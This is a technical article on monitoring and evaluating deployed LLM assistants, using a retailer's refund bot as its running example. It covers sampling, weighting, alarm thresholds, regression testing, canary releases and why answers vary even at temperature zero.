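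The retailer has little reason to stream. A 150-token support answer takes about 1.5 seconds to write at 100 tokens a second, and most customers will wait that long. "Yes, we will refund you" is also so short that a streaming check could hardly stop it in time. Streaming makes more sense for a 3,000-token report, which would otherwise make the reader wait 30 seconds.

### After a failed check

When an answer fails the check, the software can have the model try again. Suppose the assistant wrongly grants the refund in 20% of its attempts, and the check catches 90% of these errors. Without a check, 20% of customers with this question get a wrong answer. If the software retries once and sends the customer to an employee when the second answer also fails, 2.4% get a wrong answer and 3.2% reach the employee. The retry works better if the software adds the reason for the failure to the prompt,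 such as "this order is 41 days old and the limit is 30".

Retries need a limit, because each one is another chance for the check to miss a wrong answer. If the assistant misreads the refund page every time and the check misses one error in ten at random, the chance that a wrong answer reaches the user is 10% after one attempt and 65% after ten.

The software can also correct the answer. This is safe for a wrong price, but changing "60 days" to "30 days" in the refund answer would leave the next words, "so you qualify", in place. In common cases like this one, the retailer could replace the whole answer with a fixed message that gives the purchase date and the 30-day limit. If the retailer has enough staff, an employee can handle unusual cases, such as the late delivery. A plain refusal is cheapest, but it leaves the customer without an answer.

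If the answer is already streaming, the software can only stop it, replace the rest with safe text, or let it finish and send it for review.

### Why a fast check usually wins

A live check delays every customer, including the great majority whose answers are fine. Uber's classifier, which screens both requests and answers, finishes 90% of its calls within about 61 milliseconds. At the other extreme, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting takes 232 seconds to begin its answer, according to Artificial Analysis, so using it as a live judge could keep a customer waiting almost four minutes. Smaller models and lower settings are faster.

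False alarms matter as much as speed, and according to hamel.dev, teams design most live checks to produce very few. Suppose 1,200 of the retailer's 100,000 daily answers wrongly grant a refund. A fast check with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would catch 960 of them and hold back 99 good answers. A slower judge with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 3% would catch 1,140 and hold back 2,964. The judge would catch 180 more violations but hold back 2,865 more good answers.

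Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If every wrongly promised refund cost the shop $89, the extra 180 catches would save about $16,000 a day. If a false alarm only triggers a retry, the customer loses a few seconds, whereas a refusal might lose the sale. The retailer can avoid much of the conflict by running the fast check on every answer and the slow judge only on answers that appear to grant a refund, so customers asking about opening hours wouldn't have to wait for the judge.

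## The case for scoring answers continuously after release

A judge model that takes almost four minutes to reply is too slow for live chat, but the retailer can run it overnight on yesterday's answers. Engineers who favour continuous evaluation accept that its scores come too late to help the customer with the headphones, but they argue that the retailer cannot fix failures it has not noticed. Only real traffic shows what customers ask and how often the whole system, including its prompt, documents and tools, goes wrong.

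Sampling also keeps the cost down. If the retailer scores 400 of its 100,000 daily answers, it makes 0.4% of the judge calls needed to score them all. It can then use a slower and better judge, and its staff can read many of the sampled answers.

### Faults that appear later

Some failures are hard to detect when the answer appears because the evidence does not exist yet. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, studied 8,537 real requests to SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their team runs. Among users who returned after a session that ended in a technical failure, 38.6% repeated their earlier request, compared with 6.4% after one that ended successfully. An output check cannot use this signal because it runs before the user returns.

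The researchers also had judge models examine 107 sessions closely, and their tests flagged 55 of them. Tests for technical faults, such as a missing answer, flagged only 6, so an operator who watched only for errors would have missed 89% of the problem sessions. In 27 sessions, the only sign of trouble was the user's behaviour, such as repeating a request or giving up. The researchers deliberately chose more difficult sessions than a random sample would contain, so the 89% does not describe all of SharpInsight's traffic.

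Reading a whole report can also reveal faults that reading part of it misses. To save money, Ren and Ahn first gave the judges only the beginning and end of each long report, typically about 6% of the text. The judges found no contradictions in 90% of the reports. When they read 20 of these reports in full, only one was free of contradictions.

Other faults leave every technical measure looking normal. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes an agent that relied on a user-profile service. When the service became slow, the software used old or default values without reporting an error, and the agent approved requests it should have refused. Engineers could find the fault only by comparing the times of the slowdowns with later decisions. The paper gives no counts, so it is unclear how common such faults are.

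### Recording traces

The pipeline starts with the trace, which should include the version of everything that could have changed. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes doing this for a language model that reduces false alarms about leaked passwords and keys. In every test run, the team recorded the versions of the prompt, model and test data, and the system's configuration. The retailer should also record the version of the refund page, so that if someone edits the page on Tuesday and wrong refunds rise on Wednesday, an engineer can check whether the failures involve the new text.

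Providers can change a hosted model without renaming it, so a model's name may not identify its version. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave Claude models 25 programming prompts. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next day, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change. Random variation between answers could also explain it. The retailer should record the date and time of each answer so it can investigate such cases.

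Next, engineers remove traffic that did not come from real users. Ren and Ahn removed the 16.1% of SharpInsight's requests that came from an internal test account or from people clicking on suggested questions. Many of those clicks returned stored reports, so only 0.2% of their reports failed to finish, compared with 7.9% for real requests. Counting the clicks would have made the agent look more reliable than it was.

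### A random sample and a suspicious one

The retailer then draws two samples. In the random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection, so the share of violations estimates the overall rate. The second sample contains answers that software flags as suspect, for example because the customer asked to speak to a person or the answer mentions a refund on an old order. Reviewers find many more failures per hour of reading in this second sample.

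Reviewers cannot estimate the overall violation rate from the suspicious sample. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, so 500 of the day's 100,000 answers wrongly grant a refund. The software marks 2,000 answers as suspicious, including 300 of the 500 violations. Reviewers who read 200 of the suspicious answers will find about 30 violations, a rate of 15%, which is 30 times the true rate.

The number also changes whenever someone adjusts the filter. If engineers tighten it to mark 1,000 answers, of which 250 are violations, the violation rate among suspicious answers rises to 25% even though the assistant has not changed. The suspicious sample also excludes the violations that the filter misses, so it can't be used to measure them.

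An operator can combine the two kinds of sample if it knows each answer's probability of selection. Each scored answer then receives a weight w, equal to 1 divided by that probability:

estimated rate = Σ w · y / Σ w

Here y is 1 for a violation and 0 for an acceptable answer. If reviewers read 200 of the 2,000 suspicious answers and 200 of the other 98,000, each answer they read represents 10 answers in the first group and 490 in the second. If they find 30 violations in the suspicious group, those count as 300. The weights remove the bias, but a single violation in the second group would still raise the estimated rate from 0.30% to 0.79%.

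*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses weights of this kind to measure how often its users see posts that break its rules. A post is more likely to enter the daily sample if it has many views or a high risk score. The weights correct for this, and the risk score never decides whether a post counts as a violation. A language model labels the sampled posts, at less than a tenth of the cost of using only human reviewers. The system has run daily for over a year.

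Reviewers should also check some answers that do not look suspicious, or they will keep finding the kinds of failure they already know. According to *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the food-delivery service Keeta divides its review capacity among three groups of customer-service conversations: those with the highest suspicion scores, those with scores near the cut-off, and those that have low scores or belong to rare categories. Keeta counts only failures that a reviewer confirms, so Jiang and colleagues treat the resulting failure rate as a lower bound.

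Some teams review live conversations only to find types of failure. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal health assistant whose developers review its conversations every week for missed emergencies, calculation errors and other recurring problems. They do not use these reviews to estimate an overall accuracy or safety rate.

### How many answers to score

If the true violation rate is 0.5%, a random sample of 400 answers contains two violations on average. If reviewers find exactly two, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from roughly 0.14% to 1.8%, so the retailer could be granting anywhere from about 140 to 1,800 wrong refunds a day. On about 13% of days, the sample will contain no violations.

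A sample with no violations still puts an upper limit on the violation rate. If a sample of 400 answers contains none, the retailer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.75%. Meta publishes estimates of how often its users see content that breaks its rules, but for some very rare violations it gives only an upper limit, because a precise estimate would require a very large sample.

A daily sample of 400 also makes it hard to notice a change. If the violation rate doubles to 1%, the sample will contain four violations on average, but on about one day in four it will contain two or fewer. The number of answers needed to detect the rise is:

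n = [a · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the usual rate, 0.005, and p₁ is the higher rate, 0.01. The value a = 1.645 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm in a test for increases only, and b = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The formula gives a sample of about 1,600 answers, which would contain an average of eight violations at the usual rate and 16 at the doubled rate. An alarm set to go off at 13 violations would detect the doubled rate about 81% of the time and go off by chance about 6% of the time, slightly more than the intended 5%.

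At 400 scored answers a day, the retailer needs four days to collect 1,600. In that time, a doubled rate would produce about 2,000 more wrong refunds than usual. The retailer could instead score 1,600 answers every day, which is only 1.6% of its traffic.

The calculation assumes that the retailer already knows its usual rate and that the scorer makes no mistakes. A scorer that caught every violation but wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable answers would report a rate of about 1.5% when the true rate was 0.5%.

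### Reading failures and naming their types

An automatic scorer can find only the faults its instructions cover, so people have to read transcripts first. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in Southeast Asia. A built-in judge scored whether the agent understood the customer, used the brand's tone and personalised its replies. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the judge flagged no failures, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 separate defects.

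Reviewers group the failures by cause, because each cause needs a different repair. Suppose the retailer's reviewers read 30 wrong refunds. In 14, the retrieval software had fetched an old refund page; in nine, the assistant counted from the delivery date; in five, it made an exception for a sympathetic case; and in two, the cause was unclear. Replacing the old page would fix the largest group without changing the model or its prompt.

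GitHub's team sorts errors by whether they came from the model, prompt, input, pipeline, dataset or label. The label is on the list because the "correct" answer in the records may be wrong. For example, a developer may close a warning about a leaked password after replacing the password, which makes the warning look like a false alarm in the records. Similarly, if one of the retailer's employees overrides the assistant's refusal and pays a customer, the refusal may have been correct and the payment an exception.

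Software can do some of this sorting. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support assistant for supercomputer users and a program that sorts its failures, separating missing documentation from a failure to find documentation that exists. The program assigned a type of failure to 1,295 of 2,174 live answers and marked 309 as having no clear cause. Experts labelled 150 answers, and the developers used their comments to improve the program's rules. Its agreement with the experts rose from 72% to 82% on those answers, and from 67% to 77% on conversations kept out of this work. The developers had tested the resulting repairs only offline, so the effect on users is unknown.

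### One scorer for each type of failure

Once reviewers have named a common type of failure, engineers write a scorer to check for it. For the refund rule, ordinary code can compare the dates in the order record, and a judge model can check whether the answer promised a refund. Other scorers might check for invented product features or replies that ignored part of the question.

General scores can hide these failures. Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* describes measures that compare an answer with a reference answer by shared words or similar meaning. Answers scored well on these measures even when they cited no source or invented a file name. In the headphones example, "You can get a refund" and "You cannot get a refund" share most of their words, so a measure based on shared words would rate them as similar.

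Narrow questions also make judges more consistent. Ren and Ahn had two Claude models classify how SharpInsight sessions ended. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.63 when the models chose the outcome directly. It rose to 0.81 when the models answered factual questions, such as whether the user had repeated a request, and fixed rules determined the outcome from their answers. The researchers also dropped questions on which the models disagreed too often. For example, one model flagged 53 cases of overclaiming and the other flagged 15. Agreement does not prove that the models are right, since both can make the same mistake.

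Engineers therefore compare each scorer with human labels before they trust its numbers. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical support assistant at a government agency that may suggest repairs but cannot carry them out. The first scoring instructions told the judge to compare the assistant's answers with what human operators had done, so it penalised the assistant for not performing the repair. This produced a false hallucination rate of 60%. People noticed the mistake when they checked 20 of the judge's verdicts. The team then corrected the instructions and started again.

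The human labels should cover both random and flagged answers. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), a study of software that turns questions into database queries, the judge's agreement with people (kappa) was 0.42 on 200 random cases but only 0.04 on 234 cases the judge had flagged. A team that checked only the random cases would have thought the judge moderately reliable, although its flags were little better than guesses.

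### Tracking rates and setting alarms

The retailer plots each type of failure over time and by the version of the prompt, model and refund page. It also separates the results by customer group and kind of request, because an average can hide a serious problem in one group. For example, SharpInsight failed to deliver an answer to 3.6% of requests overall, but in its normal chat mode, 38.7% of the responses that appeared within five seconds were failures, compared with at most 0.2% of those that took between 10 and 120 seconds.

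Estimating a rate for a small group of requests takes a larger sample. If 2% of the retailer's requests concern gifts, a random sample of 400 contains about eight gift requests, too few to estimate a rate. The retailer can draw an additional random sample from gift requests alone and report their rate separately.

Every alarm rule produces some false alarms. A daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm produces about 18 a year for each type of failure. Pinterest limits the disruption by passing an alarm to the person on call only when the weekly change exceeds a threshold set for that policy. Before anyone accepts the change as real, staff run the labelling model again on the same posts, and experts check the positive labels that affect the estimate most.

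False alarms become much more common if engineers treat several answers to one person as independent evidence. To measure this, Ren and Ahn randomly split SharpInsight's users in half 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures. The halves had no real differences, so every alarm was false. A test that treated each request as independent gave at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users can change a rate. Grouping requests by user and adjusting the thresholds reduced this to 4.5%.

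The stricter test had less power to detect real problems. The failure rate had to rise by 3.2 percentage points, from 3.6% to 6.8%, before the test had an 80% chance of raising an alarm. The rate of repeated requests had to rise by 18.1 points, from 13.6% to 31.7%. The retailer's random sample of 400 answers would seldom include the same customer twice, so this loss of power matters more for operators that score all their traffic or have few users.

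### Regression sets

When reviewers confirm a failure, they add it to a regression set, the past failures and other important cases that engineers run before every change. For the headphones case, the entry contains the customer's message, the order record, the refund page and a scorer for the correct outcome. Engineers should also add similar cases. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) recommends including related questions and versions in the other languages the agent supports. The retailer could add orders that are 29, 30 and 31 days old to catch mistakes in counting days.

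The same work recommends closing a case only after the system has passed it in at least three consecutive rounds of testing. But if the assistant still grants the refund one time in five, it has a 51% chance of passing three rounds in a row with one attempt in each. Engineers therefore need to run each case several times per round. Chishti and colleagues repeated each prompt three to five times and found that some answers passed every test in one run and failed in another.

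*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested whether advice that sounds helpful can damage a working prompt. It used two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, at a temperature of zero. One task was to extract data in a strict format, and another was to answer questions from supplied sources and cite them. Each model received a basic prompt for the task and several versions with general instructions added. The table gives the number of cases out of 30 that passed every check.

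| Prompt | Qwen, extracting data | Qwen, answering from sources | Llama, extracting data | Llama, answering from sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 26 | 0 | 19 |
| General rules added to the request | 22 | 9 | 2 | 22 |
| Full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 28 | 16 |
| General guidance written to avoid conflict with the task | 25 | 21 | 29 | 16 |

The general rules that raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 reduced its cited-answer score from 26 to 9. The 95% intervals for the two cited-answer scores, 70% to 95% and 17% to 48%, do not overlap. Llama's cited-answer score rose slightly with the same rules, so an engineer could not have predicted the effect on one model from the effect on the other. Some smaller differences, such as Llama's fall from 19 to 16, may be due to chance.

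Both models are small and old. Commey wrote the tasks, prompts and checks, and ran each case only once. The checks looked for citation marks and expected words, which doesn't prove that an answer was faithful to its sources. The results therefore don't show how often a new prompt would harm a current model, but they do show that an engineer who tested only extraction could have released a prompt that ruined the other task.

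Chishti and colleagues recommend a separate pass mark for each kind of risk. In their example of a coding assistant, a new version must pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the required format every time and produce no security violations. If it fails any of these, someone reviews the change before it goes live. If the scores were averaged together, better database code could hide a new security problem.

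The size of the test set determines how small a drop in quality it can detect. Commey's rough guideline is 400 to 600 cases for each version to detect a difference of five percentage points. That is about right if the old version passes around 95% of the cases, but far too few if it passes half. A set of 50 past failures can show whether known problems have returned, but not that overall quality is unchanged.

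### Testing the fix and releasing it

Engineers next run the proposed fix on the regression set and compare it with the current version. GitHub's team changed one major component at a time, because testing a new prompt and a new model together would not show which one caused a difference. It set a minimum recall in advance, then looked for the version with the fewest false alarms. The final version produced 95% fewer false alarms on the team's test data while meeting that minimum. The team treated this as grounds for a live experiment, since the test data could not show how the system would behave in every real case.

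The live experiment can be a canary release, in which a small share of users receive the new version first. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process at FlowX.AI, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. A fix must first show a statistically significant improvement on a fixed set of cases. It then receives a small share of live traffic, for instance 10%, while the current version handles the rest. If its scores hold up, all traffic moves to it, and if they fall, the software automatically restores the old version. The paper's results are illustrative figures for an invented insurer, so they are not evidence of how well the process works.

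A canary release limits the damage from a bad fix. If the retailer's new prompt doubles the violation rate from 0.5% to 1%, a full release causes 500 additional wrong refunds a day, while a release to 10% of customers causes 50. The retailer should assign each customer, rather than each message, to a version so that nobody switches versions mid-conversation.

Comparing two live versions takes more data than comparing one version with a known rate, because both rates are uncertain. With the same 5% and 80% settings, the retailer would need to score about 3,700 answers from each version to detect a doubling from 0.5% to 1%. A 10% canary produces 10,000 answers a day, so the retailer could finish within a day if it could score that many. At 400 scored answers a day from each version, it would need more than nine days.

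To roll back, the retailer needs the whole earlier configuration. If it released a new prompt and a new refund page together, restoring only the old prompt would create a combination nobody has tested. A rollback also can't withdraw a refund the assistant has already promised. Staff can use the stored traces to find the affected customers and decide whether to honour the promises.

### A working pipeline at a food-delivery company

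Keeta, owned by the Chinese company Meituan, built this kind of pipeline for customer service in seven regions, including Brazil, Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia. It wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its own cheaper 31-billion-parameter model. Jiang and colleagues describe six versions that served customers between July and October 2026.

An outside model continuously screens finished conversations and selects some for close review. For each selected conversation, it records what the customer asked for, what the agent did or promised, which rules applied and whether the evidence is sufficient. A separate reviewer model then challenges the finding. Neither model is shown which version produced the conversation or how other software scored it. A conversation counts as a failure only if the reviewer confirms it and the evidence is complete. Otherwise, it counts as expected behaviour, inconclusive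 or a failure of the review process.

The next step is to find the cause. Engineers fix faulty tools and unclear instructions, and only the model's own errors are used to train the next version. Each new version must then score at least as well as the current one in 559 simulated conversations. The score combines the share of conversations completed correctly with the share that contain a confirmed failure. The new version then shares live traffic with GPT-5.4, and a person must approve its promotion. The previous version stays available.

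| Version | Simulated conversations with a confirmed failure | Simulated conversations completed correctly | Live customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6.42% | 93.00% | 4.57 points lower |
| After one round | 4.35% | 93.12% | 8.02 points lower |
| After two rounds | 4.72% | 94.58% | 4.87 points lower |
| After three rounds | 4.47% | 95.30% | 3.13 points lower |
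| After four rounds | 4.11% | 95.17% | 0.34 points higher |
| After five rounds | 1.97% | 94.10% | 1.73 points higher |

GPT-5.4 had a confirmed failure in 4.60% of the simulated conversations and completed 96.80% correctly. The last version's failure rate was 1.97% (11 conversations), with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.5%. Its live satisfaction score was roughly equal to GPT-5.4's, with no significant difference between them. Replacing GPT-5.4 completely would reduce the cost of each service order by 70.5%.

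The first round supports the argument for measuring live results. The share of simulated conversations with a failure fell by about a third, while the gap in customer satisfaction widened from 4.57 to 8.02 points. The simulation gave no sign of the wider gap, though it may be partly noise, because few customers leave ratings and the kinds of request changed between periods.

Keeta's results are also limited evidence for continuous evaluation. The company did not train a comparison model on data that left out failures from live traffic, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from finding them. The large fall in failures was measured in simulated conversations, and Jiang and colleagues do not report a comparable fall in live ones.

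### Official duties and guidance

The law requires some operators to monitor their systems. Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. A shop's refund assistant would not normally count as high-risk. The Act as passed in 2024 applied this duty to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so a provider needs to confirm which date applies to its system. In the United States, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, recommends monitoring AI systems in production. A 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues discusses the difficulties of such monitoring but creates no new duties. Neither Article 72 nor the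 NIST framework sets a sample size or a maximum failure rate, so each operator must choose its own.

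## How much answers to the same request vary, and how errors grow

An engineer who finds a wrong refund in yesterday's traces may send the same prompt to the model again and get a correct refusal. That refusal doesn't show that the fault is gone, and neither answer shows how often it happens. To judge what a test proves, the retailer needs to know how much its assistant's answers vary.

Much of the variation comes from randomly sampling each token. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token instead, but the answers can still vary.

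### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Computers store the numbers in a language model with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

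A model adds up many numbers to compute each token's score, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why that order changes. A server saves time by processing requests from several users together, in a batch. The batch size affects how the software splits each sum among the chip's processors, which can change the order of the additions. Because the batch size depends on how many people are using the server, the retailer's customer can get a different answer to the same request at a busier or quieter time.

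When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU), the results were identical to the last digit, but they changed when the batch size changed. The lab rejects the explanation engineers often give, that answers to the same request vary because processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

These rounding differences are usually tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers continued from different words.

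Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference would not have misled anyone.

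The lab then replaced the operations that depended on batch size with versions that always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Answers also vary with the hardware. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, using the 16-bit numbers common in practice. The accuracy of one reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a 30-problem maths competition, or about three problems. Two models that do not write out long working varied by less than 2 points. With 32-bit numbers, the reasoning model's accuracy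 on the competition did not vary.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds driver versions and library updates to the list of causes. An operator who rents a model from a provider can control few of these.

### Repeatable answers and reworded questions

Fully repeatable answers would let the retailer's engineers reproduce a failure from its trace, but would not make the assistant correct. If the most likely answer to the headphones question is "yes, we will refund you", every customer who sends that exact question will get the same wrong promise.

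Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, gave a model each question from a multiple-choice exam ten times. They called the model consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% of the questions, but it consistently chose a wrong answer on 18% of all questions, and comparing several answers would not reveal these errors.

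Small models were less consistent. Llama 3 8B gave consistent answers to 53% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 and to only 11% at 1.0. Yet its overall score had a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point across repetitions, because the gains and losses cancelled out. The retailer's daily failure rate could be just as steady even if the same customer gets a refusal one day and a refund the next.

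Customers also word the same question differently. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) tested two small models at temperature zero, running each prompt 20 or 30 times. With an unchanged prompt, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. With synonyms and other small changes to the prompt, the figures rose to 57% and 27%. The study counted answers as distinct if their wording differed at all, so it doesn't show how often the meaning changed.

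Pandey describes a system that told employees whether a user had access to a resource. Employees could ask in ordinary language on a web page or through another program that sent structured fields. The decision itself sometimes changed, even when the user and resource were the same. Each channel worked acceptably on its own, so engineers found the fault only by sending matched requests through both. The retailer could test the headphones question the same way, using several wordings and both chat and email.

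### How often the decision changes

Differences in what a model agrees to do matter more to an operator than differences in wording. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model refuses a harmful request in one run and answers it in another. The study gave 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds (numbers that determine the sequence of random draws) at each temperature. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

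| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Some of these changes came from the judge, not the model. At temperature zero, this was true of at least 9 of the 81 requests whose label changed for Qwen 2.5.

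Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. Most of the unstable requests were ones where the rule is unclear. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm. If refund requests follow the same pattern, the retailer's assistant will answer more consistently on a plain 41-day refund than on a parcel that the courier delivered late.

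All four models are small. Results from 2026 on leading models depend heavily on the task. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), agents extracted 25 facts from datasheets in each of three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got all 25 right every time, while Qwen3.6-27B got 23, 19 and 15. The researchers traced Qwen's failures to a known conflict between the serving software and the model's reasoning mode. With reasoning turned off, it got 25, 24 and 24.

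Harder tasks produce more variation. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%, but Opus 5.5 varied more from one attempt to the next. It earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and all five times on 9, while GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 and all five times on 15. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best one would do better with Opus 5.5, but a retailer whose customers see only one answer would value GPT-6 Astra's consistency more.

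Open-ended questions gave the least stable answers. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight leading models the same 100 customer comments. They asked each model three questions, such as what the top three complaints were, and repeated each question ten times. To compare two runs, they calculated:

churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

Here K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two answers, and M is the number of themes that match in meaning. If two answers list five themes each and two match, the churn is 0.6. Average churn ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so most themes changed between identical runs.

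The researchers then tried storing a fixed set of themes and assigning every comment to them in advance. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 comments, churn fell from 0.77 to 0.10. Splitting the comments among ten model calls without stored themes did not help. The exact values depend on how strictly the software matches themes, but stored themes were more stable at every setting the researchers tried. They did not test whether the stable answers were more accurate.

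If the retailer's continuous evaluation has a model name the main types of failure afresh each week, new types will appear even when the assistant has not changed. The retailer should have reviewers settle the list of types first, then use the model only to assign failures to those types.

### What a passed test proves

Suppose the assistant wrongly grants the 41-day refund 1% of the time. An engineer who tries the question once has a 99% chance of seeing a correct refusal, and one who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of seeing only correct refusals. But if 1,000 customers ask, about ten will get the wrong answer.

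When n runs produce no failures, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p that solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an assistant passes all n test runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n. With 300 runs the bound is about 1%, because an assistant that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 300.

| Runs, all correct | Chance of this if the true failure rate is 1% | Highest plausible failure rate |
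|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 75 attempts on the datasheets, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. Even a 1% limit on the failure rate may not reassure the retailer. If 2,000 customers a day ask for late refunds, up to 20 a day could get a wrong promise.

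The limit also applies only to requests like the ones tested. Suppose every wording of the refund question fails one time in a hundred. An engineer who runs a single prompt 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If instead one wording in a hundred always fails and the others never do, the engineer has only a 1% chance of seeing a failure, because the chosen prompt must be one of the bad wordings. Running 300 randomly chosen wordings once each gives a 95% chance in both cases. The engineer can then repeat a failed prompt to learn whether it fails always or occasionally.

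Larsen recommends running each prompt up to ten times because, in the study, a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the result of repeated testing 92.5% of the time across all temperatures. Ten runs can show how a model usually responds to a prompt, but they will probably miss a failure that happens 1% of the time.

### Errors in a conversation

Customers don't always give every fact in one message. The customer with the headphones might first ask how returns work, then name the product, and only later mention the purchase date.

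In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle instructions given in pieces. They split about 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and school maths. A language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models and ran every instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

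Scores averaged 39% lower when the models received the instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. When they received all the pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the loss came mainly from spreading the information over several turns rather than from rewording it.

When instructions came in pieces, the models' reliability fell more than their ability. For each instruction, a good run is the 90th percentile of the ten scores and a bad run is the 10th. Scores in good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs grew by 112%. Lowering the temperature hardly helped with these split instructions. GPT-4o's gap was still about 30 points even when both the model and the simulated user ran at a temperature of zero. With the whole instruction in one message, a temperature of zero cut its gap from 17.8 points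 to 2.8.

Laban and colleagues found that models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own earlier answers. In the refund example, the assistant might assume a recent purchase and say yes, then stick to that answer when the customer gives the date.

The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens to real customers. The simulated user always held back information, which some customers never do, but it also never changed its mind or gave up. The scoring favoured the longer conversations because a model got credit for its best answer in any turn, as Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 published version. The effect also depends on the task. Two models translated a document about as well when they received it a few sentences at a time as when they received it whole, since they could handle each part separately. A customer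 who asks three unrelated questions should therefore be at less risk than one who spreads a single question over three messages.

Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss fell from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the same method, reports that the average score fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o.

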